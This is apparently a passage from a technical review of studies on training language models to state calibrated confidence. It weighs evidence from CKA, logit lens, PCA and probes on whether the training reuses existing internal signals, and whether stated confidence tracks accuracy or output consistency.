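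Guo and colleagues fitted a single temperature to the original model's stated confidence to check whether training had only corrected the scale. This lowered ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, much less than training did. However, a temperature is a weak alternative here because it can't lower a confidence of 90% below 50%, and the model was right on only about a quarter of these questions. A curve that maps each stated confidence to the observed accuracy would have been a fairer comparison.

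Their main hypothesis is that the original model already had a weak internal signal of its own reliability, and that training taught the model to express it. They looked for this signal with a logit lens. A model normally computes scores for the next token from the final layer's hidden state. A logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if the computation stopped there.

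Guo and colleagues applied the lens at the point where the model was about to write its confidence, and grouped the possible digits into low, middle and high. In the original model, the late layers mostly favored high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, they favored low digits for many wrong answers and more moderate digits for right ones. This looks like a change in the readout. But the lens only detects information along the directions that the final step uses, so it could miss an estimate that earlier layers hold in another form.

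They also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the states vary most. Before training, the final hidden states at the confidence number formed a diffuse cloud. Afterwards, they lay in order from low to high confidence, with wrong answers towards the low end. Some of this change is unavoidable because the final hidden state produces the confidence number, so a model that states a wider range of numbers must have more varied hidden states there. If the original model represented correctness along a direction with little variation, PCA would not have shown it, although a probe might have found it.

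To see which tokens the training affected, Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to the next token at each position in a response. The largest change at any single token was at the confidence number, while the label before it hardly changed. Each reasoning token changed only a little, but there were so many that together they accounted for most of the total change.

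But replacing the hidden state at the confidence number had almost no effect on the output, while replacing one at a random point in the reasoning had a larger effect on average. The estimate may therefore form gradually during the reasoning, with the final position only retrieving it. Kumaran and colleagues' results for Gemma also support this interpretation. Guo and colleagues consider their result only suggestive, because replacing a single hidden state leaves the others in place.

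### What a similarity near 1 can hide

The strongest evidence for reuse in the paper comes from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same examples. For one layer, let K be the table of dot products between every pair of hidden states in the original model, after subtracting their average, and let L be the same table for the trained model. The most common form of CKA is

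CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

It equals 1 if the two models place the examples in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other.

After confidence training, CKA at the confidence number stayed close to 1 in every layer. Guo and colleagues also trained a second model to insert a marker into its reasoning whenever it was unsure. In that model, CKA at the marker fell steadily through the later layers. The two kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places, so the high CKA after confidence training doesn't just reflect a smaller update. Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training made use of an existing structure, while marker training required the model to build a new internal state.

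A CKA near 1 suggests that training left most of the hidden states' arrangement alone, but it can't rule out a much sharper, or even entirely new, representation of correctness along a single direction, because the features that vary most dominate the measure. Suppose hidden states have one coordinate for topic, with a standard deviation of 10, and another that contains only noise, with a standard deviation of 1. Training then adds 2 to the second coordinate for right answers and subtracts 2 for wrong ones. If half of the answers are right and topic is unrelated to correctness, the AUROC of a probe on the second coordinate would rise from 0.5 to 0.998, but CKA would still be 0.999.

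The CKA and PCA results are also hard to reconcile. CKA depends most on the directions of greatest variation, which are the directions PCA plots. If training had visibly reorganised the final layer along those directions, that layer's CKA should have fallen.

Guo and colleagues add a mathematical argument. They approximate one step of reinforcement learning by

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(ηr)

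where r is the reward for the response and η is the size of the step. A wrong answer at 90% confidence has a reward of −0.81, and one at 20% has a reward of −0.04. With η = 1, the step more than halves the probability of the confident response relative to the hesitant one. It can't produce a response that had no probability before, which they take as a sign that training draws on what the model could already do. But a softmax gives every possible response some probability, so this restriction excludes very little. The argument also concerns only what the model writes, and many different changes to the hidden states could produce the same shift.

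Guo and colleagues describe an existing signal that the model learns to express more accurately, although they say that training "sharpens" a confidence-related structure. Their evidence therefore mostly supports the readout-only account, but only weakly, because their methods could easily miss a small but useful change in the hidden states.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

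Training could still tie a model's confidence to the wrong existing signal. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what a model's confidence tracks after training. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions with four or ten options, drawn from MMLU-Pro, the medical set MedMCQA and a set of arithmetic problems. The models answered without writing any reasoning.

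For each question, Yax and colleagues took the probability the model gave to the right option as its accuracy. They calculated output consistency from the probabilities p₁, …, p_M of all M options:

consistency = 1 + (Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ) / ln M

Consistency is 0 when every option has the same probability and 1 when one option has all of it. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 97%, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

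They then trained LoRA adapters together with a linear probe on the final layer to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options, before the model gave an answer. The loss was based on squared error. They trained on law, physics and other subjects from MMLU-Pro, and tested on computer science, history and philosophy, which they had kept out of training entirely.

Across models and datasets, the correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test topics was 0.04 for percentages the untrained models wrote and 0.73 for a trained probe on adapted hidden states. The difference therefore combines the effects of reading the hidden states directly, having labels and changing the weights.

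Yax and colleagues could have used a probe trained on the frozen models with the same labels as their baseline. They argue instead that written confidence is the natural baseline because an untrained probe would give arbitrary outputs. Miao and Ungar trained a probe on a frozen Qwen2.5-7B, one of the ten models here, and it explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74. They used different questions and didn't hold out whole topics, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a probe can reach a correlation of this size without any change to the model.

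Confidence tracked output consistency more closely than accuracy on MedMCQA, but tracked accuracy more closely on arithmetic. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on MedMCQA, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was much too high on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

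The arithmetic test was easier to train for because its questions were simple multiplications, and the training questions included simple additions and harder multiplications. To see whether this explained the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the datasets. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic.

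The same pattern held for individual questions. A separate model measured how similar questions were, which gave each test question a distance from its 100 nearest training questions. The greater this distance, the closer the confidence tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

The order of learning fits this explanation too. The models learned to follow consistency early in training. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, they later learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly. This didn't carry over to the test topics, apparently because they had learned how well they did on particular questions.

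Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe in the middle of the network, because the probe at the final layer might have picked up only the answer probabilities the model was about to produce. The last two rows of the table show confidence's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency.

| Measure on test questions | Probe at the final layer | Probe in the middle |
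|---|---|---|
| Correlation with accuracy, all datasets | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Difference on science and medicine | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Difference on arithmetic | 0.27 | 0.02 |

With the middle probe, confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, so this information doesn't come only from the final layer. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. Judging accuracy on familiar questions may depend on later layers, although the middle probe also used the output of fewer layers of computation.

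These results favour the substitution account, with output consistency as the proxy, but the trained confidence could still have been perfectly calibrated. If a model can't distinguish right from wrong among equally consistent answers, its best option is to state the average accuracy of answers with that level of consistency. This confidence would be calibrated, even though it would follow consistency more closely than accuracy. A stricter test would compare questions with the same consistency and check whether confidence was higher when the preferred answer was right.

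Consistency, the proxy, also transferred to new topics better than accuracy, which stayed close to the training data. This is surprising because proxies might be expected to fail on unfamiliar questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may hold false beliefs as firmly as true ones, in which case nothing inside it would reveal its most consistent errors.

That may be too pessimistic in some cases, since Villuri and colleagues' probe correctly classified most of the logical conclusions that Qwen3-4B misjudged. But the probe was trained on labels for a narrow task, and the model might not have made the same errors every time.

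### Judging the question or judging the answer

It probably matters whether a model states its confidence before or after it answers. The models in Yax and colleagues' study predicted their accuracy before answering, so they had no particular answer to judge. They could learn which questions were hard, or how undecided they were among the options, but the task didn't require them to check whether a given answer was true.

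Kapoor and colleagues gave their estimators an answer as well as the question. To measure how much the answer helped, they replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the labels recording whether the original answers were right. A model trained on this data can learn which kinds of question tend to be answered wrongly, but not what makes an answer fit a question. It did about as well as the frozen probe and much worse than a model trained on the real answers.

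The frozen probe may therefore have detected little beyond the difficulty of the question. Classifiers on ordinary sentence embeddings did about as well as the frozen probe on open-ended MMLU, even though they had no access to the answering model. But the adapted models had learned something about how answers relate to questions, which is the best evidence in the four studies that training can teach a model to detect more than question difficulty.

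However, what the trained models learned also applied to other models' answers. Mistral 7B was better than Llama-2 7B at predicting whether Llama-2 7B's answers were right. If an estimator works at least as well on another model's answers, it probably relies on the content of the answer rather than an internal signal of its own certainty. That makes it closer to a general truth detector, since it has to assess claims it didn't make. But a wrong answer can still look plausible to many models.

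Guo and colleagues' model seems to have changed in the other direction. When they sampled several responses to the same question, the standard deviation of the stated confidence fell from 0.121 before training to 0.062 afterwards. Part of this drop could be a reduction in noise. But a model can only rank a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question if it gives them different confidence, and most of the improvement they report is in how confidence differs between questions.

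### The missing truth probe

The four studies measured different things, at positions where the model was already judging an answer or preparing to state a confidence.

| Study | What the training target was | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Whether a given answer is right | The last layer, after the question and answer |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer is right | The confidence the model writes |
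| Guo and colleagues | Whether the model's own answer is right | Mainly the hidden state at the confidence number |
| Yax and colleagues | The model's accuracy on a question | The end of a request for confidence |

Calibration training acts directly on the position of the confidence number and may leave the hidden states for ordinary statements unchanged, so a sharper signal at that position doesn't imply a clearer general truth direction. Likewise, a CKA value near 1 at that position can't show that the general truth direction stayed the same.

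Another problem is that an assistant has to answer questions and state its confidence with the same weights, and two of the four models don't. Kapoor and colleagues' adapters are active only when the model rates an answer. Yax and colleagues' adapters leave the model unable to answer questions, so we may learn little about such an assistant from any change in the model's hidden states. ConfTuner and the Brier-trained model from Guo and colleagues are closest to what the commenter had in mind.

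Guo and colleagues fit probes to the hidden states of both an original and a trained model, but the probes used different positions, so they don't provide a before-and-after test. The trained model was the one that inserts a marker to signal uncertainty, and its reward isn't a proper scoring rule. A probe on the hidden states around its first marker predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.614 at the first layer and 0.738 at layer 16. The original model's probe used the hidden states just before the answer and served as a baseline for deciding when to look up more information.

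The data wouldn't have allowed a like-for-like comparison at the marker. Before training, the model used the marker in 133 of 1,100 test responses, and only about three of those had right answers, too few for a meaningful AUROC. After training, it used the marker in 649 responses, about 150 of which had right answers. A truth probe avoids this problem because researchers can give both models the same statements, half of them true and half false.
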